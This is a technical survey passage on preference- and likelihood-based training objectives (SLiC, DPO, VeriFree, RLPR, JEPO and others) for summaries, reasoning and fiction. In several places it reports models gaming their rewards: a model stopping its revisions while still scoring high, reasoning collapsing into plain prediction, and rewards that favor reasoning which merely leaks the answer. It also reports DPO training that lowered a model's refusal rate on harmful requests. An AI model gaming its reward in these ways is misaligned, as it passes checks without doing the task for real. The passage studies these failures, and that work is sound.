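The margin loss depends only on differences between the f values of finished candidates, so subtracting 5 from every f leaves it unchanged. A model can therefore order all 16 candidates correctly while giving each a tiny probability and assigning the rest to texts that nobody ranked. The order is enough for ranking candidates, but generating a summary also requires sensible probabilities for each next token, which the model learns by training on the likelihood of the reference.

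Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, found this term less essential. Their method, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), also ranks a model's candidates by similarity to the reference, but it measures similarity with the model's own internal representations of the two texts. For a better candidate y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, its most successful loss is

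max(0, δ − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x))

where δ is the margin. A second term keeps the model near its starting point, using either the likelihood of the reference or a KL divergence. About 85% of the improvement in ROUGE remained without that term. Neither paper explains why BRIO depends on it so much more, though the losses and training settings differ.

SLiC uses the total log-probability, without adjusting for length. Before SLiC training, removing the length adjustment from beam search lowered ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.74 to 39.37. After training, the two versions scored 46.49 and 46.44, so beam search no longer needed the adjustment.

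Held-out likelihood was still useful for choosing which saved model to start from. When Zhao and colleagues started from the one with the lowest perplexity on references, ROUGE rose by an average of 4.9%, compared with 4.0% when they started from the one with the best ROUGE.

### Human preferences in place of similarity

*SLiC-HF* keeps the same loss but lets human preferences decide which summary is better. For posts in TL;DR, training lowers

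max(0, δ − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x)) − λ log p(y\* | x)

where λ is now the weight on the reference's likelihood. The pairs can come from two sources. The direct version uses the summaries that people compared in the OpenAI project, which other models had written. The other version samples eight summaries per post from the model being trained and ranks them with a separate network that learned from those comparisons.

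| Training | Average length in words | Wins against references, by the ranking network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| Sampled and ranked | 38.0 | 86.2% |
| Sampled and ranked, with the best sample in place of y\* | 37.5 | 85.5% |

In the last row, replacing the human summary in the likelihood term with the model's own top-ranked sample made almost no difference. The term therefore acts mainly as an anchor here, and any decent text that the model can already write seems to work as the reference.

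The training pairs for the models in the last two rows were chosen with the ranking network, so it is a biased measure of those models. Human ratings support the result, though less strongly. Crowd workers compared the reference with summaries from three models. They chose the *SLiC-HF* summary 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the summaries from the two models trained only by likelihood 5% each. The *SLiC-HF* summaries also scored highest for quality, at 3.82 out of 5, and workers judged 96.6% of them factual, compared with 94.2% of references.

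In a separate comparison, people preferred this model's summaries to those of OpenAI's much larger feedback model 66% of the time. However, its summaries were longer, averaging 37 words against 33, and at equal lengths the two models did about equally well. Labelers in the original project favored longer summaries, and a model trained on their choices learns the same preference. In the direct version, summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, and the researchers had to stop training at a version that the ranking network scored highly. They suspect the cause was training on summaries from other models, which were unlike anything this model would write.

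### The log-ratio as a reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on pairs, but it scores a summary by how much its probability has changed since training began, β log(p/p₀). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls this score the policy's implicit reward. As the earlier derivation showed, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the score equals the true reward apart from a constant that cancels when two summaries of the same post are compared.

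In the earlier beach post example, β was 0.5. The faithful summaries A and B had a reward of 1, and C, which mentions a picnic that isn't in the post, had a reward of 0.

| | Starting probability | Best policy | β log(p/p₀) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, faithful | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| B, faithful paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.15 |
| C, invents a picnic | 0.30 | 0.055 | −0.85 |

The implicit rewards differ by 1, as the original ones did. A and B have equal implicit rewards, although A is two and a half times as probable. BRIO and SLiC train the model to give a better summary a higher probability, whereas DPO trains it only to increase the better summary's probability by a larger factor. If a better summary starts out 1,000 times less probable than a worse one, a reward advantage of 1 at β = 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to the worse one by 7.4, which leaves the worse summary 135 times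 as probable.

For a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β w [∇ log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log p(y⁻ | x)]

where w is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Without this weight, Rafailov and colleagues found, the model can degenerate.

In tests on TL;DR with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the references about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% at a temperature of zero. PPO's results deteriorated much more than DPO's at higher temperatures. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On CNN/DailyMail articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the references 36% of the time and PPO 26%. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone barely improved on the supervised model,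 so most of DPO's gain came from contrasting them with rejected ones.

How DPO compares with PPO depends on how well each team tunes PPO, which is hard to do. DPO also has a weakness, which is that it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Swamy and colleagues found that it works better when applied to fresh samples ranked by a reward model.

### Why the preferred summary can become less probable

DPO's loss, like BRIO's margin loss, depends only on a difference between summaries, so it can fall even when the preferred summary becomes less probable. Suppose a preferred and a rejected summary both start with a log-probability of −30, and training lowers the preferred one to −35 and the rejected one to −45. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, although the preferred summary is now about 150 times less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call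 this likelihood displacement.

The DPO loss allows the preferred answer's probability to fall, but the network's structure causes the fall. If training could adjust each token's score separately, a single step on two one-token answers would always raise the preferred answer's probability. In a real model, a token's score is the dot product of the token's own vector with a hidden vector that represents the context, so changing the hidden vector changes every token's score at once. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

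In a made-up example, a model should prefer "No" to "Never", and the token vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden vector changes each token's score by the dot product of the difference and that token's vector.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
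| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.85 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Never | 0.05 | −3 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.46 |

"No" gains on "Never", as it should. But subtracting two similar vectors removes the negation they share, and what remains points toward "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

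The effect is dangerous when a model is being trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each request and trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly contrasted similar answers. Training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Displacement does less harm if the probability goes to equally good texts. Two summaries of one post are often similar, so training could easily lower the probability of both, but the probability they lose may go to other good summaries. A mathematics problem has few correct answers that could receive the lost probability, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as one reason why several earlier experiments found that DPO hurt mathematical reasoning.

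### Keeping preferred texts probable

A common remedy adds the likelihood of the preferred text to the loss, much as BRIO and *SLiC-HF* add that of the reference. If λ is the weight on this term, each step becomes

(βw + λ) ∇ log p(y⁺ | x) − βw ∇ log p(y⁻ | x)

Once the model orders a pair well, w is close to zero and the contrast has little effect, but the likelihood term keeps raising the preferred text's probability. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the fall in refusals. Razin and colleagues also scored each pair by how similar its texts' hidden vectors were. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusals by more than the likelihood term did. Counting differences in wording did not identify the harmful pairs.

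The likelihood term reinforces every token of the chosen summary, as likelihood training usually does, even though the better of two summaries may still contain an error. For this reason, researchers have recently looked for anchors that don't require imitation.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a weaker optimization problem, in which the penalty covers only the summaries in the dataset. If t is a summary's probability divided by its starting probability, the KL penalty on that summary is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Over all possible summaries these terms balance, because probability taken from one summary must go to others. Over just two summaries, the penalty is lowest when both fall to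 37% of their starting probability. If some summary outside the dataset is at least as good, both fall to 37% or less at every optimum of the weaker problem.

Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TL;DR comparisons, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. So the probability of preferred summaries can fall without the model writing worse ones.

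Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They found that a few outlier tokens cause much of the fall. After DPO, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response had typically lost about 10 nats. A 10-nat loss on one token makes the whole summary about 22,000 times less probable, even if the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same.

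Their remedy penalizes changes in the combined probability of the two texts, adjusted for length. This lets probability move from the rejected text to the preferred one while discouraging shifts between the pair and unseen texts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores rose in relative terms by more than 20% on a test of general instructions and by more than 9% on other benchmarks. *ACPO* (2026) also reports displacement in models that handle images, where the implicit reward of preferred answers rose briefly and then declined.

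### Implicit rewards as judges

The log-ratio can also score new texts, like an ordinary reward model, but it often ranks them less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this implicit reward with explicit reward models, using the same starting models, comparisons and loss for both. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden vector at the end of a text, which tends to represent the text's meaning, while an implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "beach" at some point in a summary takes probability from "seaside" there, so a faithful paraphrase can lose reward when the original gains it.

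In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked those answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had moved the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction. After training on a large set of chat comparisons, explicit models again did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data did not cover.

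Razin, Lin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good answers to judge them. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but could not produce any. This counts against the simplest version of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, in which judging is easier to learn than writing, though fitting a policy to limited data may still be harder for other reasons.

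Explicit rewards have the advantage when familiar subjects appear in new words, as they do in summaries of new Reddit posts. This favors training a separate judge and using it to rank fresh samples, as the sampled version of *SLiC-HF* does. That version's three-point lead over the direct version is consistent with this, but the same judge both chose the training pairs and measured the lead.

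## The likelihood of a reference as a reward for reasoning

Since at least 2024, researchers have also used references to train a model's reasoning. The model reads a question and samples a chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. The reward is higher when the model assigns a higher probability to the human-written answer after this reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning could use the same human-written answers, but this method also uses them to train the model to write reasoning that no person wrote.

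The usual way to train a model to reason is to reward it when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. This works for mathematics and code, but less well for a question such as "Is quantum physics deterministic?", an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026). If the reference is "No", a typical rule-based checker rejects the answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic." No simple checker exists for summaries, but using the likelihood of a reference as the reward doesn't require one.

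### The two parts of the gradient

Write z for the reasoning and y\* for the reference. With log-likelihood as the reward, the quantity to maximize is

J = Σ p(z | x) log p(y\* | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible chains of thought. In the earlier policy gradient, the model's parameters affected only the probability of the sampled text. Here they also affect the reward, because the model being trained computes it. The product rule therefore gives two terms, and replacing ∇p with p ∇ log p turns both into averages over sampled chains:

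∇J = Σ p(z | x) [log p(y\* | x, z) ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y\* | x, z)]

The term with ∇ log p(z | x) is a policy gradient for the reasoning. The other term is ordinary supervised training on the reference, with the sampled reasoning in the context.

In the beach post example, helpful notes raised the log-likelihood of "going to the beach" from −3.44 to −2.30. Suppose the model writes helpful notes half the time and useless notes the other half, and the useless notes leave the log-likelihood at −3.44. The average reward is then −2.87. Subtracting it from each reward gives the helpful notes a weight of +0.57 and the useless ones a weight of −0.57, so the policy gradient makes the helpful notes more probable and the useless ones less probable. The supervised term makes "going to the beach" more probable after either kind of notes.

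A model can therefore raise this reward by learning to predict references, without reasoning any better. If the model stops writing reasoning, the policy gradient has nothing left to train and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning.

### Turning token probabilities into a reward

Published methods differ mainly in how they combine the probabilities of the reference's tokens. Suppose the reference has three tokens, "beach date tomorrow". After one chain of thought, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. After another, in which it plans to call the date a "trip", it gives them 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9.

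| Measure | First chain | Chain that plans to write "trip" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the reference | 0.648 | 0.0081 |
| Average token probability | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability | −0.43 | −4.82 |
| Perplexity | 1.16 | 4.98 |

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), uses the probability of the whole reference as the reward. If the model sampled an answer after the first chain, it would match the reference 64.8% of the time, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would average 0.648. VeriFree gives that average directly, which removes the noise from sampling an answer, but it keeps the faults of exact matching. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, points out that VeriFree avoids accepting wrong answers, as a model-based checker may, but rejects correct answers that are worded differently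 from the reference. Adding equivalent answers to the references helped only slightly.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) averages the token probabilities instead, because a single synonym can make their product tiny. In the table, the word "trip" reduces the probability of the reference by a factor of 80 but the average by only 30%. The average is not the probability of any text, though it resembles the objective of Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which also adds up token probabilities. *RLPR* then subtracts the reference's score without reasoning and sets negative results to zero. If training compares chains for the same question, the subtraction cancels out and only the floor at zero has an effect.

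*NOVER* (2025) bases its reward on perplexity and aims to train reasoning on any text-to-text task. Perplexity is measured per token, so long references do not produce larger rewards just because they are long.

The choice between probability and log-probability as the reward matters most for long references. If a model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is about 2 in 100 trillion. At the more realistic 0.86 nats per token from the beach example, it is about 10^−112. Reasoning that improves the log-probability by 10 nats raises the probability to about 10^−108, which is still far too small a reward to change the model's parameters. The same improvement raises the log-probability reward by 10, whatever the starting point.

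Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would make such tiny probabilities usable, but nearly all the credit would go to one chain. If three chains give the reference log-probabilities of −250, −255 and −260, the highest probability is about 150 times the next.

### Combining several chains

A model can reach the same answer through many chains of thought, so its overall probability of producing the reference is the average of its probabilities after each chain, weighted by how often it writes that chain. If it writes the two chains in the table equally often, that average is 0.328, and its logarithm is −1.11. The log-probability reward instead averages the two logarithms, which gives −2.62. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average.

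*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduces JEPO, which narrows this gap. It samples a group of chains and rewards the group with

log [(p(y\* | x, z₁) + … + p(y\* | x, z_G)) / G]

where G is the number of chains. To find the credit for one chain, JEPO subtracts the same quantity computed without it. One good chain in the group is enough for a fairly high reward, while the plain log-probability reward penalizes every bad chain heavily. Its developers tested it on problems ranging from short calculations to proofs.

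*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates expected success to log-likelihood more generally. Let p now be the probability that a model answers a question correctly, as judged by a checker. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes p, while maximum likelihood would maximize

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. The leading term alone is p − 1, which has the same gradient as p. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The approximation is good when p is close to 1 and poor when success is rare.

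The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, so maximizing log p gives more weight to hard questions. A question the model answers correctly 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, while one it answers correctly half the time gets a weight of 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives both a weight of 1.

The method estimates this gradient by sampling N attempts and averaging ∇ log p(attempt) over the successful ones. *RL2ML* (2026) restates that this estimate follows the first N terms of the series, which gives a weight of [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p. With 16 attempts, the hard question gets a weight of 14.9 instead of 100, because the model usually fails all 16 and learns nothing.

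If "correct" means identical to the reference, p is the probability of the reference averaged over chains. Expected success is then VeriFree's objective, and JEPO approximates log p. But sampling would never produce an exact copy of a 300-token reference. A likelihood reward avoids this problem because it scores the reference without requiring the model to generate it.

### Credit for answers in other words

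Conditional expectation reward, the method of Xiao and colleagues, scores an answer a that the model has written. It measures how probable the reference is after the kinds of reasoning that lead to a:

reward for a = Σ p(a | x, zⱼ) p(y\* | x, zⱼ) / Σ p(a | x, zⱼ)

where the sums run over the sampled chains z₁, z₂ and so on. Suppose the model samples two chains for the question about quantum physics.

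| Answer | Probability after a correct chain | Probability after a mistaken chain | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" (the reference) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The paraphrase gets the same reward as the reference because the same reasoning leads to both. If the model writes the two chains equally often, the average reward is 0.35, which is also how often it answers "No". Xiao and colleagues prove that this reward always has the same average as exact matching, so the two differ only in how they distribute credit among answers.

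Wrong answers can also get credit if they tend to follow similar reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer, 14, received 0.752, while 13 received 0.313 and 94 almost nothing. The 13 probably came from reasoning with a small slip, so giving it partial credit may be useful in training, but a checker would give it zero.

After training on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had higher average accuracy with this reward than with exact matching, VeriFree, a rule-based checker or a model-based checker. The method is less suited to summaries because the probability of a particular long answer can differ by many orders of magnitude between reasoning chains. One chain would then dominate both sums, and the reward would roughly equal the probability of the reference after that chain.

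### Results on questions with short answers

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and tested it on seven sets of questions, three of them mathematical.

| Training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.9% |
| VeriFree | 49.4% |
| Model-based checker | 52.0% |
| Rule-based checker | 52.6% |
| RLPR | 53.6% |

*Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison with human labels on general questions, in which a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher RLPR score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. The figure was 69% for a model-based checker and 61% for a rule-based one. The review also warns that the same method gets different scores in papers that grade answers differently.

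Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of these rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, and changed only the reward or loss. Two of their four datasets have short answers that a program can check. For each question, they sampled 32 chains from the model and compared each chain's reward with the average of the others. The table shows Llama's results on MATH, a set of competition problems with about 7,000 training examples.

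| Training | Accuracy, greedy choice | Accuracy, temperature 1 | Perplexity on references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Supervised, without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

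With greedy choice, all four rewards worked about equally well, and the differences are small for an experiment with two runs per method. VeriFree and average probability are almost tied, so RLPR's lead over VeriFree in the previous experiment may come from other differences between the two methods, such as RLPR's rule for dropping questions on which all chains score alike.

At temperature 1, the model trained on log-probability is much less accurate than the one rewarded for correct answers. Suppose a chain of thought leaves two possible answers, one of which is right 60% of the time. The log-probability reward is highest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling from those probabilities is right 52% of the time, while always choosing the likelier answer is right 60%. Rewards for correct answers push a model toward always choosing the likelier answer, so sampling barely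 lowers its accuracy. But when this model is wrong, it has often given the right answer almost no probability, which explains its perplexity of 13.9.

Which of these is better depends on the use. The log-probability reward helps users who want to know how confident the model is, and users who want a single answer lose nothing with it if they decode greedily.

Reasoning clearly helps on these problems. Log-probability training reached a lower perplexity than supervised training on the answers alone, and three times the accuracy. With groups of four chains, JEPO had no clear advantage over the plain log-probability reward under greedy choice, so the researchers considered its extra computation unnecessary.

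In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) found a similar tie on mathematics and science, where models averaged 31.5% whether they were rewarded for correct answers or for log-likelihood. On four broader tests of knowledge, the models rewarded for log-likelihood scored higher, at 36.4% against 34.6%.

The paper's method also gives different credit to different words of the reasoning. It compares each word's probability when the prompt includes the correct answer to its probability under the original model when the prompt doesn't. Words that the answer makes more probable get more credit, within limits that keep words in good reasoning from being penalized. This raised the averages to 34.0% and 37.0%. Without the limits, the average on the broader tests fell to 34.3%, below the average for the plain likelihood reward. The gain on mathematics and science is also partly due to chance, because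 more than half of it comes from a single competition of 40 problems, where the score rose from 20% to 30%.

### Long answers and the loss of reasoning

The other two datasets in the experiment by Kwiatkowski and colleagues have long answers that no program can check. One contains mathematical proofs, and the other, Alpaca, contains responses to everyday instructions. Each has about 50,000 training examples. The table shows Llama's results on proofs.

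| Training | Perplexity on references | Length of reasoning in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| Supervised, without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic for 300 tokens. The log-probability reward improved its predictions, but only as much as supervised fine-tuning did. By then the model had stopped reasoning, with only 9 tokens left, including formatting. Qwen's reasoning on proofs shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and both models' reasoning nearly disappeared on Alpaca too.

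The reasoning started to shrink because shorter reasoning earned higher rewards from the beginning. In 1,000 chains sampled from the original models for each of 100 problems, longer chains tended to be followed by a lower log-probability for the reference. A proof was also more predictable directly after the question than after the model's own reasoning. On short mathematical answers, log-probability training also shortened the reasoning at first, but the reasoning later grew back, presumably because those answers are hard to guess without working them out.

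The researchers tried three ways to preserve the reasoning on long answers:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the model close to the original and its reasoning long, but made its predictions of the references worse.
- A penalty for each token below a minimum length had the same result.
- Training the model first to predict references after its own reasoning kept the later reasoning at 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

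They suggest that useful long reasoning may take longer to learn, because it is harder to tell which of its many tokens helped. They also suggest that a model has time to work things out internally while it processes a long answer. Teacher forcing is a simpler explanation. By the middle of a proof, the model has already read a correct first half, which probably helps it more than its own reasoning does. The same would apply to a summary, whose opening words reveal much of what the writer chose to cover.

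More training might change the result. The JEPO project trained its models for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and they eventually predicted long answers better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning did.

The larger limitation is that Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored long answers only by the likelihood of the reference, and no reader judged the quality of the models' own proofs or responses. This measure favors the methods that train on it directly. The results for GOLD and InstructGPT also showed that a model can write better while predicting references worse. So the experiment shows that reasoning did not improve prediction, but not whether any of these rewards improved the writing.

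### Finding the words that depend on reasoning

Testing the models' own answers gives a different ranking. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise paragraphs of scientific papers in response to reviewers' comments and to answer medical questions. The references in both tasks are often hundreds of tokens long. The table shows how often each trained model's answer beat the original model's.

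| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L with the reference | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Average log-probability | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| Average probability | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Weighted average probability | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Full method | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Average log-probability brought no improvement as a reward, although it did well when researchers measured prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, usually because its style or formatting differs from the reference's. A negligible change in such a token's probability can change its log-probability by many nats, enough to obscure everything else in the average.

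Averaging probabilities avoids this but still hides most of the useful information, because reasoning typically affects only 2% to 3% of a reference's tokens. In a 300-token reference, that is about eight tokens. If good reasoning doubles the probability of all eight from 0.3 to 0.6, the average rises by only 0.008.

Their solution gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most between chains of thought. The model samples several chains for the same question and computes the standard deviation of each reference token's probability across them. In one example, where a section of a paper had moved, the informative tokens were "gives", "existing" and a period, which would be hard to pick out by reading the reference alone.

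The weighted reward does not check the answer that the model writes. On paragraph revision, a model sometimes stopped revising altogether and still received high rewards. The full method therefore checks the answers against a short list of yes-or-no requirements and temporarily skips a question if its answers fail too many of them. It also trains only on the questions where the chains differ most. Adding the requirements to the reward as a score worked less well, and the model again stopped revising.

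The references did not have to be written by humans. With the best of four answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference instead, the trained model still beat the original model in 57.4% of revisions and 55.1% of medical answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the human references, by contrast, made paragraph revision worse.

### Stories judged by readers

The best evidence from human readers comes from fiction. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) used the next chapter of a published novel as the reference. They chose 30 books from 2024 or later so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, and trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books.

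The process has four steps:

1. A model reads an outline of the story, a summary of earlier chapters, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.
2. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter.
3. A frozen copy of the original model computes the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan.
4. The plan earns 0 if perplexity falls by less than 0.05%, 0.5 if it falls by up to 1%, 0.9 if it falls by up to 2%, and 1 if it falls by more.

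These percentages apply to every token, so even small ones compound. A 1% fall in perplexity makes a 2,000-token chapter about 500 million times more probable. Before training, the plans raised perplexity slightly on average.

The copy that scores the plans is frozen, so the supervised term disappears from the gradient. The planning model can raise its reward only by writing more useful plans, not by learning to predict novels. The models in the proof experiment had that easier option, and they replaced reasoning with prediction.

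The plans were tested by having the frozen model write chapters from them. People who work in creative writing compared pairs of chapters, making 20 judgments for each pair of methods. The table gives the estimated probability that a reader prefers the first chapter, for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Preference for the first |
| --- | --- |
| Trained plan against no plan | 76.5% |
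| Trained plan against untrained plan | 64.7% |
| Trained plan against supervised fine-tuning | 90.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning against no plan | 15.0% |

Readers preferred the chapters written with trained plans mainly for their creativity and language. On plot and characters, these chapters did about as well as chapters written without a plan. Only the comparison with untrained plans isolates the effect of the reward, and its result of 64.7% could easily be chance with 20 judgments. The supervised model was a weak baseline because it had overfitted the small dataset and repeated itself.

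Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readers' choices, so the reward imprecisely measures something readers care about. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to any model's version.

Gurung and Lapata suggest long-form summarization as a future use. Their method separates the planner from the writer, which would suit this task well. One model could write notes on a document, and a frozen summarizer could measure how much the notes help it predict the reference.

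*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related reward to poems, stories and other creative writing. It places the reference after the model's reasoning and response, then ranks the responses to each prompt by the reference's log-probability. Another reward counts how many times the reference becomes more probable after the model reconsiders, as marked by words such as "wait". This reward ignores the size of each increase and levels off, so that the model has no incentive to keep reconsidering indefinitely.

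The results are encouraging but modest. On one creative writing test, Qwen3-8B scored 65.3 at first, 71.9 after supervised training on reasoning examples and 72.9 after training with the new rewards. On a test of following stylistic and structural instructions, the rewards raised the score more, from 42.0 to 49.8. They also beat a reward based on written criteria in every writing test in the comparison. However, language models gave all of these scores, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can be biased. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) also starts from good existing texts, but it reconstructs reasoning that could plausibly have led to them instead of rewarding new attempts.

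### What the reward misses

A reference is only one of many good answers. If notes on the beach post lead the model toward a faithful summary that stresses the man's nerves, but the reference stresses what to pack, the notes get little reward. *Checking the Checkers* reports that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases even on questions with short answers. Averaging token probabilities reduces the penalty for a synonym, but it doesn't give credit for a good summary with a different focus.

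The reward also encourages the reference's faults. In the beach example, 30% of writers invent a picnic (C). Suppose the model's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 after neutral notes, matching the human shares, and 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01 after notes with an instruction to use only facts from the post.

| Average reward | Neutral notes | Notes that say to use only facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
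| Log-probability | −1.03 | −1.81 |
| Probability | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The log-probability reward trains the model not to write the careful notes, because they make 30% of the references very improbable. The probability reward slightly favors the careful notes, but only because most writers in this example are faithful. If 60% of writers had added the picnic, this reward would favor notes that say to include a picnic.

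Notes about style can increase the reward more than notes about content. A note such as "one casual sentence in the first person" might raise the log-probability of every token in a 40-token reference by 0.05 nats, a total gain of 2 nats. Working out that the date is at the beach might raise the probability of a single token from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain of 0.69 nats. A model trained this way could get better at guessing how Reddit users write without understanding their posts any better.

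A large gain in likelihood can also mean that the reasoning just states the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats such gains as a warning sign. It trains one model to rewrite questions so that another can solve them, and penalizes rewrites that lower the perplexity of the correct answer too much. The same drop would increase the likelihood rewards described above.

A model that has not seen the answer can still guess it, and if the guess is right, a chain that states it without any argument can earn as much reward as a sound derivation. The risk is greater in GeneralThinker, where the score for each word of the reasoning comes from a prompt that contains the answer. Piao and Park acknowledge that this score may favor formatting or words that give the answer away. In summarization, guessing is harder to distinguish from reasoning, since drafting the summary is a reasonable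 part of the reasoning.

Finally, in most of these methods the model being trained also computes the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to train reasoning with less human input, warns that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. A human reference provides some of that evidence, but the model's own probabilities determine how much a chain of thought appears to help. If the model is overconfident about a stock phrase, reasoning that leads to the phrase will get too high a reward whenever the reference contains it. Gurung and Lapata's frozen scorer can have the same fault, but training cannot make it worse.
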